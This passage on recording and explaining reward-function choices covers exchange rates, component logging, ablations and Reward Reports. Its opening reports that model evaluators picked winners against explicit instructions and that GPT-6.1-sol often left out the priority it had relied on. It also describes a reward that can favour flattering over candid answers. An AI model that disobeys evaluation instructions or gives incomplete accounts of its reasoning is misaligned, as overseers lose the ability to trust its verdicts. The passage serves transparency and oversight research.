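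Six open-weight models received exact comparisons on five criteria and instructions not to pick a winner when the criteria conflicted. They picked one anyway in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. In a repeat with the two answers swapped, all 577 choices that stayed the same favoured the answer that won on more criteria, although the instructions had explicitly banned choosing this way. Models that reasoned first violated the instructions in 2 of 9,720 judgements when they received only the comparisons. But in 29.8% of 400 conflicts where GPT-6.1-sol judged the answers' text under a rubric with no stated trade-off, it did not mention the priority it had relied on.

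Training on such verdicts would build an undeclared weighting of the criteria into the reward. Someone who later read the rubric would find every criterion there and could easily think the rubric explained the result.

### Records that would help

Pan and colleagues propose declaring the permitted range of weights in advance. If x lists the differences between two answers' scores, the rubric supports a verdict only when w·x has the same sign for every permitted set of weights w. In the campus example, w·x ranges from −0.4 to 0.4, so the evaluator must either withhold a verdict or record the extra assumption that decides it. A designer could do the same for a reward by stating an acceptable range for each exchange rate and noting whenever the final choice depended on a further assumption.

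A useful record of a reward choice would give the exchange rate between components, the reason for it and a result that would change the designer's mind. An entry might read, "A right answer is worth three points of brevity, because wrong answers lead to more complaints than long ones. We will remove the brevity component if accuracy on the held-out questions falls by more than two points." Designers who tune by trial and error can still record the true reason for a change, even if it isn't a principled one. They might write that they doubled a weight because the answers averaged 600 words.

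A choice can follow a declared rule and still be wrong. Pan and colleagues tested a rule that picks one answer over another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on one. The rule contradicted a person's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when it used that person's own scores for the criteria. The figure rose to 28.8% when it used the average of other people's scores instead. A record should therefore include whose judgements the scores came from.

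Logging each reward component adds little work, since training already calculates the scores. A developer can record each component's average, spread and share of the advantage throughout training. The logs would show, for instance, that the politeness score had stopped varying by step 200 and had no effect on later updates. They would also preserve evidence of early influences that a decomposition of the finished policy misses.

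A developer can't tell from logs what would have happened without a component, and has to remove it and train again to find out. This is the most direct test of a cause, but it can mislead when components overlap. Suppose the main reward favours a candid answer over a flattering one by 0.10, and two other components each favour the flattering answer by 0.12. Removing either one leaves the flattering answer ahead by 0.02, so each component looks harmless when tested alone. Removing both puts the candid answer ahead by 0.10.

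Testing every combination of five components requires 32 versions of the reward, and eleven components would require 2,048. Removing five components one at a time still requires training six versions. Verma's formula calls for 16 runs per version to establish a five-point difference, which makes 96 runs in total. This is feasible for a small control task but probably not for a large language model, so its developers would have to use the logs to choose the few removals that matter most.

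Publishing the record would let outsiders check it. Reward Reports are a proposed format for documenting reinforcement learning systems, and developers revise each report as the system and its reward change. Any such document needs the exact reward, the discount, the conditions that end a run and the training method, because the same reward can produce different policies if the other three differ. Given what Sanneman and Shah found about workload, it would also need a short summary that groups related components, with the full list available for anyone who wants to test it.

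The most informative part of an explanation would be a list of the versions of the reward function that the designers rejected, with dates and results. Such a list is harder to invent than a paragraph justifying the final weights, which could have been written to fit any outcome. It also shows which alternatives the designers compared.
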